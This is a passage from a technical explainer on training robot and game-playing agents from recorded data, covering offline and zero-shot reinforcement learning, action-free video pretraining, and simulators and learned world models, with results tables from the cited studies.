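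High returns can also be too rare to learn from. In one of their examples, every action has a predictable result, but the method still needs around $10^{H/2}$ recordings to beat the operators on an $H$-step task, or ten billion for 20 steps. Q-learning needs only recordings of each separate step, so it could join the two operators' best halves into a 4-second run. Neither operator's recording has a return of −4, so a model asked for that return has no example to copy.

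Paster and colleagues compared the Decision Transformer with conservative Q-learning and their own remedy, ESPER, on three games of chance. ESPER groups recordings by what the agent did and labels each with its group's average return, so a lucky gamble is labelled −2.5. The best possible score is 1.

| Task | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
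| Connect Four, unpredictable opponent | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048, a sliding-tile puzzle | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

They point out that the usual tests for offline methods, including Atari games and simulated walking robots, don't reveal the problem because they are almost entirely predictable, unlike driving and conversation.

### Learning the policies first and the reward later

Another approach is zero-shot reinforcement learning. As *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines it, the learner trains on transitions without rewards from an unknown policy and cannot interact with the environment. After training, it receives a reward function and has to act on it.

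This is possible because a Q-value combines two things, where an action leads and how good those places are. The successor measure $M$ captures only the first. It counts how much time the agent will spend in each future state, with later steps counting for less. With a discount of 0.99 the counts add up to 100. Suppose a robot is holding a cup, and its policy leads to these invented counts:

| Action now | Future time with cup in gripper | On plate | On floor |
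|---|---|---|---|
| Place gently | 8 | 90 | 2 |
| Let go | 0 | 0 | 100 |

If the reward is 1 for each step with the cup on the plate, the Q-values are 90 and 0. If someone is testing unbreakable cups and wants them on the floor, the Q-values are 2 and 100. The table serves both purposes because it contains no reward:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} M(s' \mid s,a)\, r(s')$$

The difficulty is that $M$ depends on what the robot does afterwards, and the best thing to do depends on the reward. *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (2021) introduced forward-backward representations to deal with this. The method learns a whole family of policies, each with its own list of numbers $z$. A network $F$ summarises the future that follows an action under policy $z$, and a network $B$ summarises the ways of reaching a state. If $\rho(s')$ is how common a state is in the data, their product approximates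 the successor measure:

$$M^{\pi_z}(s' \mid s,a) \approx F(s,a,z)^\top B(s')\,\rho(s')$$

Putting this into the formula for $Q$ moves the reward into a single term:

$$Q(s,a) \approx F(s,a,z)^\top z_r, \qquad z_r = \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\rho}\left[B(s')\,r(s')\right]$$

The policy for $z$ takes the action with the highest $F(s,a,z)^\top z$. To use the model, a developer scores a sample of states with the new reward, averages their $B$ values weighted by those scores, and runs the policy with the resulting $z$. This step requires no training. If the task is to reach a particular state, $z$ is that state's $B$ value.

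Pretraining without rewards still has much in common with offline reinforcement learning. The training program draws a random $z$ for each update, and every $z$ corresponds to some reward, whose formula appears in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026). In effect, the method does offline reinforcement learning on a huge number of made-up rewards, which is why *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls it "pseudo reward-free". The method also inherits the problem of untried actions, because $F$ has to estimate what follows actions that the policy prefers but that never appear in the data. *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes attempts to fix this with the same kind of penalty that conservative Q-learning uses. The main advantage of the method is that one round of training serves tasks devised afterwards.

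The method cannot do this perfectly for every reward. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) proves that an exact representation needs at least as many numbers in $z$ as there are state-action pairs. An environment with 10 states and 3 actions needs 30, and a robot with a camera would need more than any network could hold. With fewer numbers, the estimates are always badly wrong for some rewards, though the proof doesn't show that these include useful ones.

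*Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to goals that a reward for each step can't express, such as visiting states in the same proportions as a demonstrator or exploring as widely as possible.

### Meta Motivo and the need for practice

Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* by training a model, Meta Motivo, to control a simulated human body with 23 moving parts. Their unlabelled data were 8,902 motion-capture clips, about 29 hours in total, of people walking, dancing, throwing and so on. The clips contain body positions but no actions or rewards. A second network learned to tell the clips from the model's own movements, and training pushed the model's policies towards movements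 that this network could not tell from the clips. This favoured humanlike behaviour over the many other things a body can do.

They compared one pretrained model with methods that train separately for each task:

| Test | Meta Motivo | Best separate training |
|---|---|---|
| Average return on 45 reward tasks | 152 | 250 |
| Reaching one of 50 poses | 48% | 98% |
| Following an unseen motion to the end | 83% | 94% |

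A larger version with 288 million parameters raised these scores to 180, 66% and 84%. Preparing and running a policy for a new reward took about 12 seconds. The lower returns also understate the model's quality. When 50 people compared videos from the reward tasks, they judged the two methods about equally successful, but found Meta Motivo more humanlike 83% of the time, against 4% for separate training. A reward for moving forward doesn't penalise flailing arms, and separate training produced policies that scored highly but looked wrong.

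Meta Motivo is weaker evidence for learning from recorded data, because it also trained for 30 million steps in the simulator. At 30 steps a second, that is about 278 hours, or nearly ten times the length of the motion capture. Tirinzoni and colleagues tested whether recordings alone would be enough by training an offline version on all 30 million transitions from the original model's simulator training, for the same number of updates. The offline version did substantially worse.

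The model senses only its own body, so it can't handle objects or find its way around a room. It also performs poorly on movements unlike those in the clips, such as movements on the ground. *BFM-Zero* (2025) applies the same method to humanoid robots, again with practice in a simulator. *OMG* (2026) describes both models as working close to the level of individual movements, whereas a foundation agent would also need to decide which movements to make.

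### Recordings from agents that were only exploring

Few existing datasets contain the variety that these methods need, so Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, produced some. Their project, ExORL, has three steps:

1. An agent explores a simulated environment with no task. It might seek out states that it predicts badly, for example, or try to visit as many different states as possible.
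2. A program adds rewards for a chosen task to the recordings.
3. An offline method learns that task from them.

One dataset held a million exploratory transitions from a simulated two-legged walker, and another held a million from an agent learning to stand. Across four tasks, policies trained on the exploratory data did 106% better on average than those trained on the standing data. The standing data worked well for training standing but poorly for walking, running or flipping. A single exploratory dataset was enough to nearly solve both standing and walking.

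In their experiments, behaviour cloning failed on exploratory data, as expected, since there was no competent behaviour to copy. TD3, an ordinary reinforcement learning method with no safeguard against untried actions, usually beat the three methods designed for offline use. When the data already include most bad actions and their results, a critic is less likely to overestimate untried actions, and caution mostly limits the policy. With a quarter exploratory data and three quarters from the other task, TD3 did nearly as well on new tasks as with exploratory data alone.

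More exploration generally helped, from 100,000 transitions up to 10 million, though the gains on running were levelling off before the policy had mastered it. But a simulated arm that sought novelty spent its time outside the area where its task took place, and it learned more from recordings of random movements than from its own exploration. All of these experiments used simple simulated bodies and rewards that a program could compute exactly.

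### Setting the missing rewards to zero

Developers often have a few recordings with rewards and many without. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, gave every unlabelled transition a reward of zero, the lowest possible, and then ran offline reinforcement learning on all the data. If a task gives a reward of 1 on its last step and zero before that, this mislabels only one step of a successful 324-step recording.

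The test used a simulated hopping robot, with 10,000 labelled transitions and about a million unlabelled ones. A score of 100 is roughly expert level. "Selected" means the method used only the unlabelled transitions that its critic rated highly.

| Labelled data | Unlabelled data | Labelled only | Zero rewards | Zero rewards, selected | True rewards for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Random | 77.1 | 78.8 | 82.1 | 86.1 |
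| Expert | Medium | 77.1 | 64.8 | 78.1 | 64.6 |
| Expert | Expert | 77.1 | 108.4 | 106.1 | 112.3 |
| Medium | Random | 28.7 | 9.9 | 33.2 | 38.9 |
| Medium | Expert | 28.7 | 106.7 | 108.9 | 107.5 |
| Random | Medium | 9.6 | 47.1 | 63.5 | 69.8 |
| Random | Expert | 9.6 | 95.9 | 101.2 | 102.8 |

Adding unlabelled data hurt performance in two cases. When the labelled data were expert and the rest medium, even training with the true rewards gave 64.6, so the medium data themselves caused the problem. When the labelled data were medium and the rest random, true rewards would have helped, so the incorrect zero rewards were the cause. Selecting the data fixed the problem in both cases.

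The most striking results, such as the rise from 9.6 to 95.9, come from using expert unlabelled data. Ten thousand random transitions and a million zero rewards contain hardly any information about what the task rewards. The gains probably arise because offline methods keep the policy close to the data, so a million expert transitions pull it towards expert behaviour whatever their rewards. Yu and colleagues' theory also counts better average behaviour in the data as one source of improvement. To the extent that the gains come from this, the method is imitation and needs recordings of competent behaviour.

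Maze experiments give better evidence that agents can learn from recordings that weren't made for the task. With 10,000 expert transitions alone, a simulated four-legged robot scored 17.2 in a medium maze and 0.7 in a large one. Adding unlabelled recordings of movement around the maze, with their rewards set to zero, raised the scores to 82.7 and 33.1. Using a model trained to guess the missing rewards instead gave 0 in both. On ten camera-based tasks with a simulated arm, adding unlabelled data with zero rewards raised the average success rate from 60.8% to 67.3%. Selecting which unlabelled data to use raised it to 75.0%, about the same as with true rewards. In the mazes, the selective version matched a method that first pretrained a representation on the unlabelled data, so an elaborate pretraining stage isn't always necessary.

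### How the methods compare in 2026

Forward-backward representations are no longer the best zero-shot method across the board, as *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (2022) found them to be. Zheng and colleagues reimplemented seven methods because earlier papers reported inconsistent results on the same tests. One was their own "one-step" version of forward-backward, which learns the successor measure of the recorded behaviour only, so the forward representation $F$ no longer depends on a policy that changes during training. In a toy world with three states, the one-step version converged and the original did not.

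The first four rows of the table are average returns on exploratory data from ExORL, where the maximum for the walking robots is 1,000. The other rows are success rates, in percent, on OGBench, which includes the long cube and maze tasks.

| Environment | Forward-backward | One-step version | Best of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 400 | 379 | 619 |
| Running robot | 271 | 378 | 187 |
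| Four-legged robot | 246 | 645 | 546 |
| Reaching arm | 10 | 22 | 23 |
| Large maze | 25 | 30 | 34 |
| Maze with teleporters | 16 | 11 | 29 |
| Moving one cube | 2 | 3 | 30 |
| Scene with several objects | 6 | 8 | 19 |
| Moving one cube, from camera images | 12 | 14 | 13 |
| Scene with several objects, from camera images | 13 | 16 | 11 |

No method is best on every task. The best results in the mazes and with objects in the middle rows come from methods that explicitly learn how far one state is from another, which suits goal-reaching tasks. The one-step version is simpler and often better than the original, but it evaluates routes by the recorded behaviour. If operators who carried a cup by a short route usually dropped it, that route looks bad even for a robot that would hold on. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their policies may fall short when a task needs several rounds of improvement.

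The absolute scores matter more for a foundation agent. The best zero-shot method moved a single cube to its goal 30% of the time, in a simulator, with exact positions as input. Yarats and colleagues nearly solved walking and standing from exploratory data, but their method was given each reward before training. Methods that prepare for any reward still perform much worse on each one than methods trained for it. Developers can recover some of the lost performance by training the zero-shot policy further, which Zheng and colleagues found to be efficient.

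### Whether unlabelled data are easier to get

Someone still has to collect unlabelled trajectories, and a robot arm costs the same whether or not anyone records a reward. The successes above also depended on data with wide coverage. Tirinzoni and colleagues report that when coverage is poor, forward-backward models tend to collapse into a few policies that are of little use for the tasks of interest.

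Pretraining can use poor recordings that behaviour cloning would waste. A novice at the Liuzhou training centre may need 300 attempts to produce one usable movement. Behaviour cloning would waste the other 299, but a model that learns to predict the results of actions can train on them all. The gain in useful data is less than 300-fold, because failed grasps of the same cup have a lot in common. For existing datasets, the gain may be modest. In the Hugging Face copy of DROID, adding the 14,268 failed episodes to the successful ones would increase the number of episodes by about a quarter.

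Doing without the operator would save more. At DROID's 15 steps a second, a robot could collect ExORL's million transitions in about 18.5 hours, running overnight with nobody steering. Somebody would still have to pick things up off the floor, and a robot arm exploring at random can break itself or its surroundings, so the approach suits a padded bench with cheap objects but not roads or hospitals.

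Someone also still has to provide rewards when the model is used, by scoring a set of sample states for the new task, but this is far less work than labelling every recording.

Nearly all these methods also need recorded actions, which rules out most of the million-hour collections of head-camera video. Meta Motivo could learn from motion capture without actions only because it could try actions in a simulator to find which ones produce those movements.

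## Learning from video that records no actions

Video is by far the largest record of people doing things. People film repairs, recipes and games for their own reasons, just as they write text. YouTube users upload about 500 hours of video every minute, or about 263 million hours a year. At that rate, they upload more than 100,000 years of video, the size of Goldberg's gap, in under four years. Much of it is music, talk and scenery, but video collections of people working with their hands already reach a million hours, about fifty times the amount of public robot data.

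Video shows what people did but doesn't record the actions in a form a robot could copy. Researchers have inferred the real actions, invented substitutes for them, or measured people's hand movements and converted the measurements into robot movements.

### Inferring key presses from a game

An inverse dynamics model infers which action led from one observation to the next. At OpenAI, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, used one to learn Minecraft, a game of digging and building with no set goal, from videos that players had posted online:

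1. Paid contractors played for about 2,000 hours while software logged their keys and mouse movements.
2. The team trained an inverse dynamics model on these recordings.
3. That model labelled about 70,000 hours of online video, or 35 hours for every hour the contractors had played.
4. A larger model learned to play by behaviour cloning on the labelled video.

So few labelled hours were enough because recognising an action is easier than predicting one. Suppose a player is standing in front of a tree. A policy has to guess whether the player will chop it, walk round it or check their tools, and that depends on the player's plans. If a piece of the trunk vanishes half a second later, the player was obviously chopping. As *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) explains, the labelling model receives later frames as well as earlier ones, whereas the policy has only the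 past:

$$\text{labeller: } P(a_t \mid o_1,\dots,o_T) \qquad \text{policy: } \pi(a_t \mid o_1,\dots,o_t)$$

The clone could do some useful things without further training. Fine-tuning it by imitation and reinforcement learning produced skills that reinforcement learning from scratch could not. One was crafting a diamond pickaxe, which takes a good player over 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions at 20 actions per second. The fine-tuned agent crafted one in about 2.5% of ten-minute games.

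The clone also had two weaknesses that more video would not fix. It had learned from many different players, so it pursued no particular goal. Its input covered only the last 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds, so it had no record of anything it had done before that, such as filling a chest.

Minecraft suits this method because every player uses the same keyboard and mouse, so one small labelled set works for all the videos. Computer work has the same advantage, and Baker and colleagues name it as another field where public recordings lack action labels. A screen recording shows the pointer moving and text appearing. Copying a paragraph with a keyboard shortcut changes nothing on the screen, but a labeller with access to later frames can infer that it was copied when it appears in another document. Developers could therefore train agents on software tutorials without logging the keystrokes of the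 people who made them, although recordings of real office work would expose the same private material that Meta's staff objected to sharing.

People and robots don't act through the same commands. A labeller trained on a robot arm can't recover arm commands from video of a human hand, because the hand used none.

### Inventing the actions

Another approach lets the model make up its own action labels. *GR00T N1*, Nvidia's model for humanoid robots, learned from human video in this way, according to Amirian and colleagues. *JoyAI-RA 0.5* (2026), from a research group at the retailer JD.com, gives a detailed recipe. An encoder receives two consecutive frames and compresses the difference into a short list of numbers $z_t$, called a latent action. A decoder receives the first frame and $z_t$, and has to reconstruct the second frame:

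$$z_t \sim q(z \mid o_t, o_{t+1}), \qquad \hat{o}_{t+1} = T(o_t, z_t)$$

The decoder already has the table, the cup and the wallpaper from the first frame, so $z_t$ only needs to contain what changed. The loss includes a penalty that grows with the amount of information in $z_t$, because otherwise the encoder could store the entire second frame there. If the penalty is too strong, $z_t$ will contain no information, and the decoder can only produce a blurred average of the possible next frames.

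If a hand lifts a cup in one video and a gripper lifts a box in another, the model may give the two changes similar codes, even without labels for lifting. The JD.com group used these codes to train a world model that predicts the next frames from the current one, sometimes with the codes and sometimes without. The robot's policy then took the world model's internal features as an extra input. The codes never control the robot directly, and the policy still learned its movements from trajectories with real actions.

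A latent action captures whatever changed between frames, which may not come from what the actor is doing. In head-camera video, for example, a glance at the clock shifts the whole image. The group tried to reduce this problem by also scoring the reconstruction on motion and depth.

In a test on a real robot, using the codes to train the world model raised the average score on familiar desk tasks from 87.3 to 92.1 out of 100. Leaving out the latent-action stage lowered the score on unfamiliar tasks and settings from 75.5 to 46.8. Leaving it out also removed the world model's training on 53,000 hours of human video, so the drop reflects the value of the whole stage and not of latent actions alone.

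### Turning hands into grippers

If software can estimate where a person's hands are, it can treat the person as an oddly shaped robot. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Open-HumanWAM*, prepared 50,000 hours of head-camera video in this way. Their program:

1. drops clips in which the hands are out of view, the estimated track jumps about, or nobody is doing anything;
2. expresses each wrist's position relative to the camera, so that "forward" means the same in every dataset;
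3. rotates each wrist's axes to a common convention, with one axis pointing at the knuckle of the middle finger;
4. converts the distance $d$ between the tips of the thumb and index finger into a gripper opening between 0 and 1.

$$g = \frac{d - d_{\text{closed}}}{d_{\text{open}} - d_{\text{closed}}}$$

If the gap is 2 centimetres in a closed pinch and 10 in an open one, a gap of 4 centimetres gives an opening of 0.25. Each moment becomes 16 numbers, eight per hand: three for position, four for orientation and one for the opening.

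The filters discarded about half the data, keeping 50,000 of about 104,000 hours. This method also ignores three of the person's fingers, because a simple gripper has only two. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps all five by converting the person's hand pose into joint angles for a robot hand. The team trained on up to 7,831 hours of human video alongside 346 hours of real-robot data, and success rose with each increase in the share of human video.

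*EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured which parts of a movement carry over from people to robots. The researchers trained a vision-language-action model, which is a robot policy built on a model of images and text, and a world-action model, which is built on a video generator and predicts future frames as well as actions. They trained each on about 350 hours of robot data and between 1% and 100% of about 1,850 hours of human video. As the human data grew a hundredfold, the error in predicting a real robot's wrist position fell by 20.2% for the vision-language-action model and 18.8% for the world-action model. The errors for wrist rotation and fingertips did not fall consistently. The researchers suspect that fine movements don't transfer because human hands and robots differ too much and the estimated poses are too inaccurate. This supports Goldberg's complaint that software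 can't recover precise finger movements from ordinary video.

Success in simulated kitchens rose from 38.3% to 43.8% for the vision-language-action model and from 39.6% to 45.4% for the world-action model. Each percentage comes from 240 attempts, so the gains are 13 and 14 extra successes. Either gain could be due to chance, though it is less likely that both are.

### Predicting video first and adding a robot later

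Meta's V-JEPA 2, from 2025, uses no action data until the end of training. It first trained on over a million hours of internet video, with parts of each clip hidden. The model predicted a numerical summary of each hidden part instead of its pixels, so it didn't have to guess the position of every leaf on a moving tree.

Meta then trained a second network on less than 62 hours of robot recordings from DROID, which include the arm's movements. That network learned how the summary changes when the arm moves in a particular way, which made the whole system a world model that a robot could plan with. Given a photograph $g$ of the desired result, the planner looks for the movements whose predicted outcome is closest to it:

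$$a^*_{1:H} = \arg\min_{a_{1:H}} \left\| P\big(E(o), a_{1:H}\big) - E(g) \right\|$$

$E$ turns an image into a summary, and $P$ predicts the summary of the image after the movements. The robot makes the first movement, looks again and replans.

Robot arms in two laboratories that had contributed no training data could then pick up and place unfamiliar objects 65% to 80% of the time. At the Chinese market price, 62 hours of robot data would cost roughly $4,000 to $9,000, which almost any laboratory could afford. But the tasks were simple, and people had to supply pictures of intermediate steps as well as the final goal. A system like this can also train policies inside the world model, without a robot.

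### Five thousand hours of each

None of these results shows whether video is a better or worse starting point than robot data. Ma and colleagues compared the two directly in *HumanScale* (June 2026). Starting from the same video generator, they pretrained one copy of a world-action model on 5,000 hours of egocentric video with estimated hand movements, and another on 5,000 hours of recordings from several kinds of robot. They then fine-tuned both models on 1,500 demonstrations of 15 tasks by an AgiBot robot. Finally, they tested how well each model predicted the robot's actions in held-out recordings of those tasks and in recordings of 25 other tasks.

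| Pretraining | Error on the 15 tasks | Error on 25 unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.0103 | about 0.0268 |
| 100 hours of human video | 0.0080 | 0.0234 |
| 5,000 hours of human video | 0.0067 | 0.0204 |
| 5,000 hours of robot data | 0.0071 | 0.0254 |

Pretraining on robot data and on human video worked about equally well for familiar tasks. On unseen tasks, the error stayed near 0.025 with robot pretraining however much data the team used, but kept falling with more human video. Multiplying the amount of video by a given factor lowered the error by roughly the same amount each time. Going from 100 to 5,000 hours cut it by 0.0030, so at the same rate, cutting it by another 0.0030 would require 250,000 hours in total.

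Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to variety. A hundred hours of their video contained about 45,000 clips, compared with 8,000 in a hundred hours of robot data, because people move faster and pause less. They kept the test tasks out of the robot pretraining data but don't describe doing the same for the human video, which may have shown people doing similar things. Much of the appeal of human video is that it contains almost every common task, although some would call this possible overlap unfair.

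On a real robot, the model pretrained on human video succeeded 92.5% of the time with familiar objects and 90% with new ones, compared with 40% and 0% for the model without pretraining. The published summary reports these gains of 52.5 and 90 points in the same sentence as "the same amount of pretraining data", which wrongly suggests a comparison with robot pretraining. The trial included no robot-pretrained model, so the claim that human video beats robot data rests on prediction error, which can be a poor guide to how well a policy acts.

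### From 100 to 50,000 hours

*Open-HumanWAM*, published in November 2026 by much the same team, tests policies in RoboTwin 2.0, a simulator in which a two-armed robot does 50 tabletop tasks. After pretraining on human video, each model learned from 50 demonstrations per task, all recorded against a plain background. It then attempted the tasks in that setting, in one with new backgrounds and table textures, and in one that also varied clutter, lighting and table height. The table gives success rates in percent for the stronger of two model designs, which predicts future frames before it chooses actions.

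| Hours of human video | Same setting as the demonstrations | New backgrounds | Everything varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.9 | 29.2 | 7.7 |
| 100 | between 87.4 and 89.0 | 49.1 | 21.5 |
| 5,000 | between 87.4 and 89.0 | 62.4 | 32.2 |
| 50,000 | between 87.4 and 89.0 | 73.2 | 42.9 |

Five hundred times as much video made no real difference in the setting where the robot had learned, because fifty demonstrations had already taught the model nearly all it would learn there. In changed settings, each tenfold increase in video added about 8 or 9 points. At that rate, raising the last column to 80% would take about 2.4 billion hours of video, nearly three times Goldberg's gap. That projection goes too far beyond the data to be trusted, but it shows how slowly results improve when they grow with the logarithm of the amount of video.

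Randomly altering the brightness and colours of robot demonstrations during training can help more than pretraining on more video. In one set of tests, models pretrained on only 1,000 hours of video and then trained on altered demonstrations succeeded over 51% of the time when everything was varied, compared with 28.6% for a similar model trained without the alterations and 42.9% for the model pretrained on 50,000 hours. Video pretraining therefore probably helps in this simulator largely by teaching models to ignore irrelevant changes in appearance, which simple image processing also teaches.

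The team also tested whether the estimated hand movements helped. With new backgrounds, a model pretrained on 1,000 hours of video without them reached 13.0%, compared with 34.8% when about half the video carried hand movements. Further video-only training hardly helped, while the other model kept improving. This matters for the proposal by Liu and colleagues because predicting the next frame is the purely self-supervised part of the method. Predicting the hand's next movement is behaviour cloning with a person as the demonstrator, and it supplied most of the benefit in this experiment.

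Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) are more positive about video without actions. In *Ego4WAM*, they found it a good foundation when a later training stage adds action-labelled human data. The two results are compatible if video-only training teaches things that a model can use only after it has seen many movements.

Findings on variety are mixed too. In *Open-HumanWAM*, success rose faster when collectors added new tasks and places along with hours. Sun and colleagues raised the generalisation score in another simulator from 5.0 to 7.8 by increasing the training data from 1,000 to 4,000 hours of the same 500 tasks. With 12,000 hours of 6,000 tasks, the score was only 7.0, and the score for precise movements fell. Rare tasks may take up training time that a robot needs to learn common ones precisely.

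JD.com's group reports steady gains from human video with no sign of a plateau, but its results show the gains slowing. With the robot data fixed, its model scored 56.9 on unseen tasks with 10% of the 53,000 hours of video, 67.7 with 25% and 72.4 with all of it. Increasing the video two and a half times added 10.8 points, while quadrupling it after that added only 4.7, so each doubling added less than before. The company also has a stake in the result because it plans to collect such video on a huge scale.

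### The robot data that video does not replace

The amount of video needed to match an hour of robot data depends heavily on the test. Deng and Zhou found that 1,000 hours of egocentric video roughly matched 100 hours of robot data. In *Open-HumanWAM*, training on 1,000 hours of video beat training on 5,000 hours of robot data in all three settings, although robot data had a small lead in the changed settings when each was limited to 100 hours. All these models were then trained on demonstrations by the robot they would control, which supplied what the video lacked.

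Without that last step, robot data count for much more. *Open-HumanWAM* also trained a model on a mixture of human and robot recordings and tested it, with no further demonstrations, on a simulated robot absent from the training data. Increasing the robot data from 2,005 to 14,618 hours raised the success rate from 2.8% to 11.5%. Adding 45,938 hours of human video then raised it to 13.9%. Robot data added about thirteen times as much per hour as human video, though part of the difference may be because the human video was added last, after the easier gains had been made.

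On a physical robot, the same mixture produced these success rates, from ten attempts at each of 20 tasks:

| Training data | Ten easy tasks | Ten hard tasks | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14,618 robot hours | 32% | 8% | 20% |
| The same, plus 15,901 human hours | 34% | 18% | 26% |
| The same, plus 45,938 human hours | 42% | 19% | 30.5% |
| As above, with robot data in half of each training batch | 31% | 27% | 29% |

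Success on the hard tasks stopped improving once the human video began to far outweigh the robot data. Filling half of each batch with robot recordings raised success on those tasks to 27%, but performance on the easy tasks got worse and the overall average fell slightly. No version plugged a cable into a power strip, or opened a drawer and put something inside. With ten attempts per task, individual results varied widely. Success at lifting a block was 80%, 70%, 30% and 90% across the four versions.

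Sun and colleagues tested how well human demonstrations can replace robot demonstrations on one task, folding a cloth. Success fell sharply when they cut the robot demonstrations from 300 to 100, but adding 500 human demonstrations of the same task brought it back to 80% in familiar conditions. With only 20 robot demonstrations, the same human data was no longer enough. Reaching 80% again required earlier training on many other tasks, including about 90 hours of robot data. Broad human video can therefore reduce the robot data needed for each new task to a few dozen demonstrations, provided that the policy has already learned from some robot data how human movements correspond to the robot's.

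Camera placement also affects how much robots benefit from human video. Most human video comes from a single head-mounted camera, whereas many robots also have wrist cameras, which help with close work. In the weaker of the two *Open-HumanWAM* designs, adding wrist cameras during fine-tuning cut the success rate with new backgrounds from 46% to about 33%, which removed much of the benefit of the human video.

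Video mainly removes the shortage of varied data. A robot company no longer has to send arms into thousands of kitchens to show a model what kitchens look like, or what happens when a full cup tips over. Measurements of contact remain scarce, including how hard to grip, how a finger should roll a screw, and what a particular motor does when the object pushes back. The evidence from wrists and fingertips suggests that ten times as much head-camera video would not supply them. Video of competent people also doesn't show a robot how to recover from its own mistakes, because a person rarely drops a cup the way a badly controlled gripper does.

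## Simulated, generated and software environments

Developers can generate some of the interactive data that nobody has recorded, using a hand-written physics simulator, a world model trained on recordings, or randomly generated decision problems. A simulated gripper, for example, can drop a cup a million times without breaking anything, and the program can record what led to each drop. Agents that work on computers are a special case because their real environment is already software, which developers can copy as often as necessary.

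### Physics simulators and the gap with reality

A physics simulator uses equations for gravity, contact and friction to calculate how objects move. The program stores the exact position of every object, so it can check whether the cup is on the plate and assign the reward without anyone watching. It can also turn a few human demonstrations into many. MimicGen, which Mandlekar and colleagues published in 2023, works like this:

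1. A person performs the task a few times with a simulated robot.
2. Software cuts each recording into stretches that concern one object, such as grasping the cup.
3. The program puts the cup and plate somewhere new and shifts each stretch to match. If the cup is now 20 centimetres further left, so is every gripper position in the grasping stretch.
4. The simulated robot carries out the shifted movements, and the program keeps the recording if the task succeeds.

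This method turned about 200 human demonstrations across 18 tasks into more than 50,000. The copies vary object positions much more than how the task is done, so they contain less variety than 50,000 separate demonstrations would. The method also discards failed attempts, which a simulator can label automatically and offline reinforcement learning could use.

Liu and colleagues also point to RoboGen, a system that repeatedly proposes a task, generates a scene for it and learns the skill. It can learn through motion planning as well as imitation, so it doesn't need a human demonstrator.

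The trouble starts when the policy moves to a real robot. Suppose a robot lifts a 300-gram cup between two fingers. Friction has to carry the weight, so each finger must press with a force of at least

$$N = \frac{mg}{2\mu}$$

where $m$ is the cup's mass, $g$ is gravity and $\mu$ is how well the fingers grip. If $\mu$ is 0.5 in the simulator, 2.9 newtons is enough. If the real cup is slightly greasy and $\mu$ is 0.4, the robot needs 3.7 newtons. A policy that learned to press with 3 newtons never drops the cup in the simulator and always drops it in the kitchen.

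Engineers usually deal with this by varying the simulator's settings during training. A robot that has practised with values of $\mu$ down to 0.3 learns to press with 4.9 newtons, which holds the greasy cup but may crush a paper one. To do better, it has to work out from the first moments of contact what kind of cup it is holding, so it needs to train in a simulator with realistic slipping.

In 2019, OpenAI trained a robot hand in simulation to turn the faces of a Rubik's cube. The training used about 13,000 years of simulated experience, more than a tenth of Goldberg's 100,000-year gap. The real hand solved the cube in 60% of attempts when the scramble needed 15 turns and in 20% when it needed 26. Simulated experience is evidently less useful than recorded experience when the simulator gets contact slightly wrong, which is Goldberg's objection to using simulators for manipulation.

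### Practising inside a learned model

A model that learns to predict what happens next can take the place of the equations. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) did this for Minecraft in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*. Their agent, Dreamer 4, learned from 2,541 hours of the contractor recordings that OpenAI made for VPT. It never played the real game during training. The method has four steps:

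1. **Compressing the video.** One network learns to reduce each frame from 691,200 colour values to 8,192 numbers. It practises by rebuilding frames after the program has hidden up to 90% of the picture.
2. **Predicting the next frame.** A second network predicts the next compressed frame from the previous 9.6 seconds of video and the player's key presses and mouse movements.
3. **Copying and scoring.** The team adds small networks that predict the player's next actions and the reward for each of 20 tasks, such as mining a log or crafting a stone pickaxe. The recordings include a log of game events, which supplies a reward when the player completes a task.
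4. **Practising.** Starting from a moment in a recording, the policy picks an action, the world model predicts the next frame, the policy picks again, and so on. The reward network scores the imagined game, and a critic estimates the rewards that would follow after it stops.

The training program improves the policy by comparing what happened in the imagined game with the critic's estimate. If the critic valued a position at 0.4 and the imagined rewards plus later estimates came to 0.6, the program makes the action taken there more likely. If they came to 0.3, it makes the action less likely. The program uses only the sign of the difference, so a task with large rewards can't dominate the others.

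A policy can learn to exploit a world model's mistakes, just as Q-learning can exploit a critic's overestimate of an untried action. If the model wrongly predicts that hitting sand produces iron, the policy will learn to hit sand. Hafner and colleagues therefore penalise the policy for straying from the behaviour clone of step 3. Half of each training batch consists of stretches in which a player completes a task, and a model trained to predict those would predict success too often. They therefore train the model's predictions only on the other half, which is an ordinary sample of the recordings.

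Dreamer 4 also relies on a human-written plan to reach distant goals. Its discount is 0.997 per action, so a reward loses half its value in about 230 actions, or less than 12 seconds of play. A diamond is some 24,000 actions away, so a reward for it alone would be worth essentially nothing at the start of the game. The researchers therefore give the agent a fixed list of 25 instructions during the test, from "mine 10 logs" to "mine a diamond". The agent learned how to do each step from recordings.

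They tested each agent in 1,000 one-hour games. The table gives the percentage of games in which it reached each item.

| Agent | Stick | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPT without live practice | 52.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clone trained from scratch | 95.0 | 53.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Clone built on Gemma 3, a vision-language model | 97.7 | 76.7 | 11.2 | 0 |
| Clone built on the world model | 98.9 | 89.4 | 16.9 | 0 |
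| The same after imagined practice | 98.7 | 90.1 | 29.0 | 0.7 |

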